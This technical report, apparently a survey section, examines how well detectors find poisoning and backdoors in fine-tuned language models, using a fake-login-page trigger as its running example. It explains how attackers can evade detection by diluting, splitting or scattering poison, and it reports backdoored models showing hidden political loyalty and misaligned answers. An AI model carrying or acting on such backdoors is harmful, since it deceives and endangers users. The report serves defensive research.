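Spectral Signatures removes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender thinks an attacker could have added. If an attacker added 100 conversations, a company that guessed 100 would remove 150, at least 50 of them clean. A company that guessed 1,000 would remove 1,500, at least 1,400 of them clean. For a given guess, the method removes the same number whether or not the data is poisoned, so that number can't be used to tell whether an attack took place.

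A method that always splits the data in two has a similar problem, but the size of the smaller group varies. Zhao and colleagues ran all three filters on unpoisoned datasets, and the table gives the share of data each one removed.

| Dataset | GradSentry | CUBE | GraCeFul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQA | 10.6% | 20.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.1% | 33.8% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 0.1% | 43.2% | 22.4% |
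| NQ | 0.6% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

GraCeFul discards the smaller of two groups, so it can never remove more than half of the data. On WebQA it removed nearly half. The 22.4% it removed on CoQA is close to what Chen and colleagues measured there with only a little poison, so the method apparently still splits the data by natural differences between examples when a small amount of poison is present.

CUBE fails in much the same way on varied data, while GradSentry's fixed fallback threshold at least allows it to flag almost nothing.

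### Testing every token

A detector that tests each of 128,000 tokens with a false positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 128 false alarms per checkpoint, so the real trigger, "cf", will be one of about 129 flagged tokens. Five checkpoints would produce about 640 false alarms, though many would be for the same tokens.

The usual correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over one checkpoint, each token's false positive rate must be 0.05/128,000, or about 4 in 10 million. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, a token would need to score 4.9 standard deviations above the mean to be flagged. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, since a few words in any dataset behave very differently from the rest.

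Testing fewer tokens also reduces false alarms. A company might test only tokens that occur in 20 to 5,000 conversations, reasoning that rarer ones can do little harm and more common ones are poor triggers. If that left 6,000 tokens, a 0.1% false-positive rate would give six false alarms. But the company has to choose the limits before seeing the scores, and it will miss a trigger outside them.

Multiple testing affects comparisons with clean runs as well. Khilar converts each of 49,152 token scores into a number of standard deviations above the average of a few clean fine-tunes. If the scores were normally distributed and their standard deviation were known exactly, the highest-scoring token in a clean model would typically reach about 4. If the standard deviation were estimated from only five clean runs, the highest score would be roughly 20, because some tokens happen to have had nearly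 identical scores in all five. A score of 10 would then be unremarkable, even though it would be extremely unlikely for a single token under a normal distribution.

### The false alarm bound for WeightWatch

WeightWatch monitors many directions and flags a message if any leaves its normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan prove an upper bound on how often WeightWatch flags clean messages.

Take one direction, and suppose n − 1 clean messages have set its range. If the next message comes from the same distribution, each of the n messages is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with probability 1/n as well. The chance of a false alarm on one direction is therefore 2/n, and for t directions it is at most

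2t/n

This is an upper bound because a message that leaves several ranges at once counts several times in the sum.

For the 1,280 directions of a 32-layer model, the bound is 2,560/n, which is uninformative until the company has processed more than 2,560 messages. It falls to 5.7% after 45,000 messages and 1% after 256,000. Zhong and Raghunathan set their ranges on 45,000 chats in the main backdoor tests and measured false positive rates of 0.20 to 0.70%, which are 8 to 28 times lower than the bound. Overlapping alarms probably explain much of the gap. The implementation also ignores violations smaller than 0.01 and leaves out the last three layers.

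For planning, a rate of about 300/n is closer to these measurements. Suppose the support company sets the ranges on 45,000 trusted messages and then runs 100,000 clean conversations through the monitor. If the ranges widen after each alarm, it can expect about 350 false alarms. If it freezes the ranges, so that the first poisoned conversation can't widen them and let the other 99 pass unflagged, it can expect about 670.

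All of this depends on new messages coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler detector, which flags a prompt if fine-tuning has changed its activation by an unusually large amount. On five poisoned models, it wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8% of ordinary prompts and 39 to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger. Safety training had changed the activations on those requests too, and the size of a change doesn't show whether safety training or poisoning caused it.

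### Clean data that looks poisoned

Clean data can look more suspicious than data with an attack in it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, applied Activation Clustering to image classifiers that nobody had poisoned. They had already found patterns, which they call natural backdoors, that made these classifiers give the wrong label. For each label, they computed the silhouette score of a set of clean images, then of a set that also contained images with such a pattern. Many of the clean sets had higher scores, so any threshold that caught the attacked sets would have flagged those clean sets too.

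The test is hard for Activation Clustering because natural backdoors exploit features the classifier learned from ordinary data. Poison inserted by an attacker should separate more clearly from clean data, as it did in the method's original tests. Still, the result shows that a high silhouette score alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

Tao and colleagues also found natural backdoors in language classifiers. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed one sentiment classifier's output for 90% of them. Anyone who searched that model for triggers would find a real one and might wrongly conclude that someone had planted it. The team attributes these weaknesses mainly to the makeup of the training data, because patterns found on some image models often worked on others trained on the same images.

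The support company's data will contain plenty of innocent patterns that imitate an attack.

| Innocent cause | Why it looks like poison | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply template | Many replies share exact wording, so their loss falls fast and their gradients group together | Whether the text is in the company's own template library |
| A new product name | A rare token appears with the same few answers, so its embedding row moves far | The product catalogue and launch date |
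| A second language | Activations form a separate cluster, and the base model may give the text a high loss | Whether the flagged group is all in one language |
| Duplicated conversations | Identical gradients add up, as they do for a trigger | Exact and near-exact copies |

Duplicates are the easiest cause to deal with because the company can remove them before scoring. If left in, 60 copies of one conversation would push the row of any unusual word in it as consistently as the 60 recall conversations push the row of the recalled part number. The other causes are part of what the company wants the assistant to learn, so it can only explain the flags they produce. It still needs to check each explanation, because an attacker could put a fake link in a copy of a real template.

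### Calibrating a detector

The best comparison is a set of clean fine-tuning runs from the same base model, with settings as close as possible to the suspect run. Khilar reports that five are enough for the token method and that they need not use the same task. Differences in training settings can still cause false alarms. The method flagged 2 of 6 clean models before correcting for the overall size of the weight change and none after, and it still detected every backdoor.

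The company can allow for the number of tokens by recording only the highest token score in each clean run and comparing the suspect run's highest score with those. If all the runs are comparable, a new clean run has a 1/(k + 1) chance of scoring higher than all k earlier ones. With five reference runs, the chance of a false alarm is therefore 17%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 reference runs and reducing it to 1% takes 99, which is practical for a small model but hardly for a large one.

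Shuffling takes less compute when the detector uses saved activations or losses, because it requires no new training. The company randomly reassigns the "cf" label, along with every other token's label, to conversations of similar length and topic, then recomputes all the scores and keeps the highest. After 99 shuffles, flagging a real score only if it is above all the shuffled ones gives a false alarm probability of 1%. But shuffling only tests whether a high score could be due to chance. The recalled part number is associated with unusual replies, so it would be flagged as easily as "cf".

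A threshold also needs testing on clean data that wasn't used to set it, preferably from another source. If the company sets its threshold on conversations from three contractors and gets a 1% false alarm rate, it should try a fourth contractor. A false alarm rate of 6% on the fourth would show that the detector partly responds to how a contractor writes. A random split would hide this, because all four contractors would appear in both halves. Zhong and Raghunathan split their chats by time, which is closer to real use than a random split.

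The lower the false positive rate, the more clean examples it takes to measure. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, set a threshold on 50 clean prompts with a target false positive rate of 5%, then checked it on 50 others with unpoisoned models. A test this small can reveal a badly wrong threshold but not much more. If a threshold sits at the third-highest of 50 clean scores, its true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 12%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a defender needs about 3,000 clean examples with no false positives, and for 0.01% about 30,000.

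Finally, the baseline has to be clean. *BackFlush* (2026) describes Pots as a method that tracks how weights drift between checkpoints, and criticises it for treating early poisoning as normal behaviour. That description doesn't match the step-by-step check that Seddik and colleagues describe, but the criticism applies to any detector that takes the start of the suspect run as its baseline. In the running example, the first fifth of the run contains about 20 poisoned conversations.

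WeightWatch has the same weakness if a trigger word is common in its calibration chats, and Zhong and Raghunathan attributed its weakest result to this. When they repeated that test with rarer words, the share of triggered requests flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain some of the failures to flag a request before the reply, but few of the cases where the request was never flagged.

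### What a false flag costs

Wrongly removing clean data can undo much of the benefit of fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' tests on WebQA with rare-word triggers, the CUBE filter discarded about 680 of the 3,061 clean questions. The resulting model answered 38.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 47.2% without filtering and 29.3% before fine-tuning, so filtering removed about half of the gain.

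The number of false flags alone does not predict the damage. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test, CUBE discarded 620 clean questions, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. With the other three triggers, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Wu and colleagues trained the output layer along with the LoRA matrices, while Zhao and colleagues trained only the matrices, which may explain part of the difference. The damage probably also depends on which questions are discarded. If the support company lost all its Spanish conversations, average accuracy might barely change while the assistant became useless to Spanish-speaking customers.

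False flags do less harm when the response to them is milder. BTU can tolerate flagging thousands of clean tokens because it resets only part of each row and then repairs the model with clean data. Jiang and colleagues still attribute its slightly lower accuracy in the rare-word tests to the larger number of clean tokens it flagged there.

### What to do with a flag

At GradSentry's WebQA rates, the support company would have about 8,940 flagged conversations. Reading them all at a minute each would take 149 hours. Reading only a random 100 would be risky, because there is a one in three chance that none of them would be poisoned.

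Grouping the flagged conversations by what they have in common works much better. If the company groups them by the links in their replies, all 100 poisoned conversations fall into one group, which a reviewer can judge from a handful of examples. The same is true of the 60 recall conversations. Reviewers should start with groups whose link the company doesn't own.

A second detector can shorten the list further. Suppose it catches 90% of the poison, flags 1% of clean conversations, and makes its mistakes independently of GradSentry. Requiring both to flag a conversation would leave 90 poisoned and 88 clean ones. In practice more clean conversations would remain, because a template or a recall can be wrongly flagged by several detectors at once. Requiring both would also let 10 poisoned conversations through, so agreement between the detectors is better for deciding which conversations to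 read first than for deciding which to keep.

Once a group looks suspicious, the company should set it aside rather than delete it, find every other conversation with the same token or link, and ask who supplied them. If it has already trained the model, it can also test the suspected trigger on ordinary messages. A flag on a whole checkpoint justifies delaying its release while someone investigates, but not throwing away the training data. If nobody can explain a group of 60 conversations, the company can train without it and lose little, but it will need an explanation before leaving out a group of 8,000.

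## Why rare or widely spread poison is hard to detect

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on an easier problem than the support company would face, usually with 1 to 10% poison and a single malicious output. In the running example, the poison is at least ten times rarer, and the attacker could spread it more widely.

"Thinly spread" can mean several things, and each weakens different signals. The simplest is a low poison rate. Suppose the company adds clean conversations until the 100 poisoned ones are only 0.1% of the data. Each poisoned conversation still has the same loss and gradient under the base model, and the embedding row for "cf" is still updated 100 times in much the same direction. This probably helps explain why Backdoor Token Unlearning still worked at a poison rate of 0.7%. A low rate mainly hurts methods that look for poison in the data or the model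 as a whole, such as clustering all the activations or comparing two checkpoints on ordinary prompts. CANARY makes the second kind of comparison, and its detection limit below 1% is unknown.

An attacker can also spread the trigger across many tokens or phrasings. If 100 different tokens each appear in one poisoned conversation, no token's row receives more than one malicious update, and no token group contains more than one poisoned example. But if all 100 replies contain the same fake address, their output-layer gradients still resemble one another, and a search for unfamiliar links finds every reply.

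Finally, the poison can be scattered over many batches or sources. A batch of only poisoned conversations would have a very high average loss at the start of training, but one poisoned conversation in a batch of 32 barely raises the average. Similarly, if all 100 poisoned conversations come from one contractor who supplied 1,000, a tenth of that contractor's work is poisoned, but if they come from 100 contractors who supplied one each, no contractor looks unusual. Scattering does not affect scores that the company computes for each conversation at a single checkpoint.

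### A limit on what clustering can find

Random matrix theory gives a fairly exact answer to how rare poison can be before clustering fails. Suppose clean activations have d dimensions and vary around their average with variance s² in every direction. Poisoned activations vary in the same way around a different average, at a distance D. As in the covariance formula for Spectral Signatures, a share e of poison raises the variance along the line between the two averages to

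s² + e(1 − e)D²

and leaves it at s² in every direction at right angles to that line. With unlimited data, this line would always be the direction of greatest variance, however rare the poison.

A defender has only n examples, and in thousands of dimensions some direction always has high variance in the sample by chance. For pure noise with variance s² in each of d dimensions, the largest sample variance in any direction is about s²(1 + √(d/n))². With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.45s² for 100,000 examples and about 30s² for 200.

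Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when a real stretch becomes visible against this background. Take s = 1 and let one direction have a larger true variance ℓ. The largest sample variance rises above the noise only if

ℓ > 1 + √(d/n)

Below that value, it converges to the same number as it would for pure noise, so it gives no evidence of the stretched direction. They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions, and conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) derives the threshold for real data that need not be Gaussian, and for any ratio of dimensions to examples. Covering any ratio matters here because a token group usually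 has far fewer examples than dimensions.

Substituting the variance along the poison's direction for ℓ gives the condition for the top direction to reveal the poison:

e(1 − e)D² > s²√(d/n)

Neither paper is about poisoning, and data made of two groups doesn't fit their models exactly, so the distances below are estimates.

In the running example, e = 0.001, n = 100,000 and d = 4,096. The right-hand side is 0.20s², so D must be more than about 14s. Poison at a distance of 10s would add 0.1s² of variance, well under the 0.45s² that chance adds to the direction with the most variance.

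Above the limit, the top direction quickly gets closer to the true direction of the poison as the distance grows. A related formula puts the cosine between the two at about 0.4 at a distance of 15s and 0.8 at 20s. The method therefore goes from missing the poison to separating it well over a fairly narrow range of distances.

The distance in Tran and colleagues' guarantee is much larger, about 77s, because their proof covers any noise with a variance of at most s² in each direction, including cases much worse than evenly spread noise.

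### What grouping gains and loses

The table applies the condition to different ways of grouping the company's data, again with 4,096 dimensions.

| Group | Poisoned | Clean | Separation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole dataset | 100 | 99,900 | 14s |
| Conversations with "cf", which also has 100 clean uses | 100 | 100 | 4.3s |
| One contractor who supplied all the poison | 100 | 900 | 4.7s |
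| One of 100 trigger tokens, each with 100 clean uses | 1 | 100 | 25s |
| One of 100 contractors who each supplied one poisoned conversation | 1 | 999 | 45s |

Grouping by token cuts the required separation by more than two thirds when "cf" is the only trigger. If the attacker divides the trigger among 100 tokens, grouping raises the required separation, and the company would do better to cluster the whole dataset. Clustering the whole dataset only works, however, if the poisoned conversations all shift the activations in a similar direction. If each token shifts them in an unrelated direction, only a hundredth of the poisoned conversations share each direction, and the required separation for the whole dataset rises from 14s to about 142s.

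The attack might well fail in that last case. The model would see each trigger token once with the fake address and 100 times with a normal reply, so training would do little to link the token to the address. For the attack to work, the 100 tokens probably need something in common that the model can pick up, such as a topic or a style. A defender who guessed this shared feature could group the conversations by it, which would bring the case close to the second row of the table.

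When poison is rare, the condition simplifies. For m poisoned examples among n,

D > s · (dn)^¼ / √m

If the number of poisoned conversations stays at 100, the required separation rises from 14s to 25s with ten times as much data, and to 45s with a hundred times as much. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to stop an attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples. Extra clean data can therefore hide the poison from clustering while barely weakening the backdoor.

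If "cf" has no clean uses, the company has to add clean conversations for comparison. Adding about two for each poisoned one is best by the condition above, though the exact number matters little.

But a company that already has a suspect token can skip the search for a direction and compare the average activation of the 100 "cf" conversations with the average of a large matched set. By chance alone, the squared distance between the two averages would be about 41s², with a standard deviation of 0.9s². A true shift of 2s would add 4s², which is more than four standard deviations. Ordinary words shift the average too, though, so the company would have to work out which shifts are suspicious.

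### Uneven noise

Real activations vary more in some directions than others. Suppose the topic of a conversation produces a variance of 100s² along one direction. Poisoned and clean activations would have to be about 315s apart in the whole dataset, or 20s apart in the group with 100 poisoned and 100 clean uses of "cf", for the direction separating them to have the greatest variance. The company could also check directions with less variance, but it wouldn't know how many to check.

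*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives an extreme example. The clean data varies very little in the direction that separates it from the poison and a lot in every other direction. As the other variances grow, the direction of greatest variance becomes almost unrelated to the poison, so the poison's scores fall near the middle of the clean scores. A filter that removes the most extreme scores then removes clean data, and the share of poison rises.

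Rescaling the data with its ordinary covariance doesn't help in this example, because it gives every direction the same variance, including the one that contains the poison, so the top direction is random. SPECTRE's robust covariance estimate avoids this, but it needs more data as poison gets rarer.

The guarantee that Hayase and colleagues rely on requires a number of examples that grows with 1/e², where e is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. For a given number of dimensions, poison that is ten times rarer therefore requires a hundred times as many examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and SPECTRE worked well with far less data than the guarantee requires, but only after discarding most dimensions, which risks losing the one that contains the poison.

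Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE also need an upper limit on the poison rate, which defenders seldom know, as *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out.

### Attacks that work below the limit

The limit would matter less if poison too rare to detect were also too rare to work. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, provide a way to compare the two in a very simple case. They analyse a linear classifier trained on random data with two labels. An attacker shifts a share e of the examples by a distance D in one direction and flips their labels. With s = 1 and no regularisation, the classifier's average output on a new example with the same shift is

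2eD² / (1 + eD²)

where a positive output means that the attack worked. For small e, this depends on nearly the same quantity, eD², as the detection limit does.

Their paper also gives the spread of the output, so we can calculate the attack success rate at the detection limit. With 1% poison and 0.013 dimensions per example, the paper's ratio for a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack succeeds about 96% of the time at the limit. At half the limit it succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier trained without poison. So even in this simple model, the attack often works over a range where the top direction contains no sign of it.

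Hayase and colleagues found such a range in image classifiers. Their attack needed about 64 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 to have any effect, but Spectral Signatures failed to detect it below around 256. Under the even-noise condition, reducing the poison from 256 images to 64 roughly doubles the required separation, from 4.4s to 8.5s. In models of code, every attack that *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examined reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% poison.

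Splitting the trigger had a similar effect on images. At a poison rate of 10%, Spectral Signatures removed 94% of the poisoned images when they all carried the same mark. When half carried one mark and half another, most escaped detection, and the attack still worked 91% of the time. SPECTRE did much better, missing 30 of 250 poisoned images with two marks and 5 of 62 with three. Attackers who know which detector a company uses can also deliberately reduce the separation.

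Granziol and Flynn suggest measuring the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how sharply the loss changes when the input does and depends less on the poison rate. If a backdoor works, a small change to the input (the trigger) causes a large change in the loss, however little poison it took to plant the backdoor. By contrast, the curvature with respect to the weights in linear regression comes directly from the covariance of the data, so a small share of poison barely changes it. In their test on handwritten digits, poisoning raised the largest curvature with respect to the weights only slightly, but the largest curvature with respect to the input much more. Their argument assumes that the trigger is a small numerical change to an image, and replacing one word with another is not obviously a small change in that sense.

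### Ten triggered prompts against 313

Zhong and Raghunathan demonstrated the effect of rarity in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They collected activations for 313 harmful prompts, 313 harmless prompts of similar form, and copies of the harmful prompts with the trigger added. For each prompt, they joined every layer's activations at the point where the model begins its reply into one vector.

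They then applied principal component analysis and plotted the prompts along the two directions of greatest variance. The triggered prompts were clearly separate from the rest when all 313 were included in the calculation, but not when only 10 were. The backdoor was the same in both cases, and only the share of triggered prompts changed, from a third of the data to 1.6%.

Under the even-noise condition, with vectors of about 131,000 dimensions, the required separation rises from about 7s with 313 triggered prompts to 30s with 10. The true separation is presumably between these two values, although uneven noise could also explain the result. With 10 triggered prompts, the remaining variation is mostly between harmful and harmless requests and between topics.

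This result comes from one model and one pair of plots, and a third or fourth direction might have shown the trigger. The prompts also came from outside the training data, whereas the support company would search its own training conversations, which the model may represent more distinctly. Still, 1.6% is sixteen times the poison rate in the running example.

A direction taken from the weight change separated the triggered prompts well in the same model. Because that direction comes from training, it depends on how much poison was in the training data, not on how many triggered prompts the defender has collected. The experiment did not vary the amount of poison.

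Splitting the trigger between two alternative words delayed detection by WeightWatch, a detector based on such directions, but didn't prevent it. The test covered nine models, each with all its weights trained, at five checkpoints. In the six models with a single trigger word or a pair of words that had to appear together, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt at every checkpoint. In the three models where either of two words worked as a trigger, it flagged between 62 and 100% of triggered prompts at steps 100 and 200, and all of them from step 300 onwards. The backdoors matured at around step 250, so the missed prompts came mostly from models that had not fully learned the behaviour. Half of the training examples contained a working trigger, so the test did not cover rare poison.

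### What the AxBench scores measure

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well methods can use a model's activations to recognise texts containing a given concept, such as programming errors. It covers 500 concepts. In the balanced test, half of the texts contain the concept. A second test adds 3,600 texts without it, which reduces the share to about 1%. The F1 score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.702 in the balanced test to 0.239 in the second, and that of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038.

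*AxBench* finds the principal component from texts that contain the concept and only then applies it to the test set. Both tests use the same direction, so the drop in F1 doesn't come from a failure to find that direction in diluted data. These figures are therefore not evidence that the methods can't find rare behaviour.

Most of the drop in F1 occurs because F1 depends on how common the concept is. A detector that flags every text has an F1 of 0.667 when half of the texts contain the concept and about 0.02 when 1% do. Principal component analysis scored only slightly better than that detector in both tests. Its AUROC, which does not depend on how rare the concept is, averaged 0.65, so it was a weak detector to begin with.

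The methods ranked in almost the same order in both tests. Taking the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept gave an AUROC of 0.94. This requires labelled examples, which a company looking for unknown poison doesn't have. *AxBench* is therefore better evidence for the problem of false alarms on rare items than for the clustering limit.

### Diluting a secret loyalty

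The clearest test of dilution in a language model uses a broader kind of backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act. It refused if the views were not extreme or if acting on them would benefit someone else. The trigger is a situation that users can describe in countless ways, so there is no token to group by.

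The dilution experiment used three 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA. Each was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times, but the amount of ordinary chat mixed in varied. An AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read 100 random conversations from each training mix and rated how concerning they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poison rate | Test conversations in which the loyalty appeared | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
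| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The behaviour persisted at all three rates, and the differences in results were within the margin of error. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

The monitor's precision fell by half, but it may have detected poison just as well in each mix. Even a monitor with constant accuracy would lose precision as poison became rarer, because the same number of false alarms would make up more of the conversations it flags. This monitor gave the top rating to exactly two clean conversations in each mix, a false positive rate of about 2%. A random 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so it caught roughly a third to a half of the poison each time. These rates are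 very uncertain because the numbers are so small.

With a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 2%, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned and 2,000 clean conversations in the running example. Lamerton and Roger argue that low precision matters less than it seems, because finding one poisoned example should be enough to start an investigation. Their argument is convincing for their data, because a reviewer could immediately tell the poisoned conversation from the clean ones that got the same top rating. According to the forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the two clean conversations with that rating at the lowest poisoning rate contained explicit content, while the poisoned one gave practical guidance for political violence.

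The fake login page would be harder to spot because the reply around it is polite and helpful. The sample would also have to be much larger. A random sample of 100 of the company's conversations would include a poisoned one less than 10% of the time. With 40% recall, the monitor would have to read about 7,500 conversations for a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned one, so the company might as well have it read all 100,000. Even then, a monitor can only flag what looks wrong, and Lamerton and Roger cite attacks in which each training example is harmless on its own.

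They didn't test any detector that uses the loss, gradients, weights or activations, but one of their measurements suggests that dilution would make some of these less effective. On ordinary chat, the output probabilities of the diluted models differed from the original model's about five times as much as those of the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model, though the difference was still small. This is probably because the diluted models were trained on much more ordinary chat. A detector that compares the models before and after fine-tuning would have to distinguish the poison's effect from this extra change.

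### Fixed triggers and broad behaviour

Lamerton and Roger also used the same LoRA settings to train the 7-billion-parameter model on a conventional backdoor, in which one fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor appeared suddenly, between 640 and 832 training examples, and worked every time by 896. The loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 examples to reach around 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. They compared only one backdoor of each kind, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller for others.

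The gap limits how thinly an attacker can spread a complicated behaviour. In the most diluted mix, examples of the loyalty made up only 3% of the data, but the model still saw poisoned examples 48,000 times. To match that in a single pass over a company's 100,000 conversations, an attacker would have to poison almost half of them without the company noticing. The fake login page needs far fewer examples because the model has only one address to learn, but repeating that address also makes the poisoned replies easy to group.

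The fixed trigger was also easiest to notice soon after the model learned it. At around 1,000 training examples, the model produced the declaration in response to 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. By 16,000 examples, this had fallen to 1%. A company would probably miss the backdoor if it tested only the finished model, but would almost certainly notice it after reading a few dozen replies from an early checkpoint. In the running example, clean conversations outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1 from the start, so the model might never go through such a phase. Checking would still take little effort, since the company already saves a checkpoint every 625 steps.

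## Must harmful data leave a recognisable trace?

Rarity, scattering and false alarms are practical obstacles, which more data or better detectors might overcome. It is a separate question whether harmful training has to be detectable at all. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. A model's behaviour changes only if its weights change.
2. When training changes the weights in a harmful way, a particular subset of the data is responsible.
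3. That subset differs measurably from benign data.
4. So a good enough monitor can find it.

### Changed behaviour and changed weights

The first premise is almost true by definition. A model with the same weights gives the same probabilities for the same text. If an assistant starts sending customers who write "cf" to a fake page, its weights (including any LoRA matrices) must have changed.

But an attacker can sometimes exploit behaviour the model already has. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make the classifier answer "tennis ball", though nobody tampered with its training data. The word "tomatoes" had a similar effect on the film-review classifier that Tao and colleagues tested. If the base model already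 has such a weakness, a monitor of the fine-tuning run has nothing to detect. The premise still holds, but the argument covers only behaviour that the monitored run introduced.

### Poison that needs clean data

The best argument for the second premise comes from retraining. If the company trains again without the 100 poisoned conversations and the fake page disappears, those conversations were responsible. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing them without retraining.

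A subset of the training data can be responsible for harmful behaviour even if each of its examples looks innocent. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts matching Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or uniquely identified Hitler, but the model adopted a Hitler persona after training on all of them.

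In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that even a group of poisoned examples can teach a model almost nothing by itself, yet create a backdoor when clean examples are added to the fine-tuning data. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment builds on *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model can pick up a trait from number lists written by a copy of itself that has the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers and no German. The same model, without the instruction, continued lists for other users.

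A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of Michael's lists, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Extra training alone does not explain this, because the rate stayed at 0% when the model trained on only the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture took.

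The table gives the main results, measured with the trigger present.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Talking as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
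| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The bird-name and digit experiments have no teacher model, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. But the bird-name figures are probably too high, because an AI judge scored the answers leniently. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in 55.5% of them.

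The last row is the most relevant to safety. Each poisoned example pairs an answer that games its grading rule with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly asks for such answers. Developers use these prompts to keep bad behaviour from spreading to situations where nobody asked for it. Every training set had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%, and one of the misaligned answers told a worried relative that button batteries are safe to swallow.

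So a fifth as many bad examples produced more than twice as much misalignment. The mixed model's rate was only 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst checkpoint, which raises the figures slightly, but models trained only on clean data reached just 5.4% when measured the same way.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. A poisoned example has two features that could account for the trait: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. Let b_task and b_trig be the shares of the trait that the model attributes to each. Training then minimises, on average,

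n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The first term is the error on poisoned examples. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The last two terms keep the model close to its starting point. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is far more prominent than a single name, so the model can use it with a smaller change in the weights.

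Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share that goes to the trigger:

b_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Ordinary test questions contain the name but not the number task, so only the trigger's share of the trait affects the answers. With q = 1 and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, that share is 3% after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 1,000 clean examples raises it to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. The clean examples show that the task doesn't produce the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

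The formula correctly predicts that unrelated clean data does not help. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. It also predicts that no amount of clean data can make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, the backdoor appeared with 500 poisoned lists but not with 400. The formula does not explain why 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

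The same formula helps settle what "responsible" can mean in the second premise. Its derivatives show how much one more example of each kind strengthens the backdoor. If q = 1 and there are equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, one more of either kind contributes about the same amount. With 20 clean examples for each poisoned one, a poisoned example contributes about 400 times as much as a clean one, and at the running example's ratio of 999 to 1, about a million times as much. Removing examples from the full dataset would therefore still identify rare poison, but training on a suspicious subset alone to test whether it does harm could wrongly suggest that the subset is harmless.

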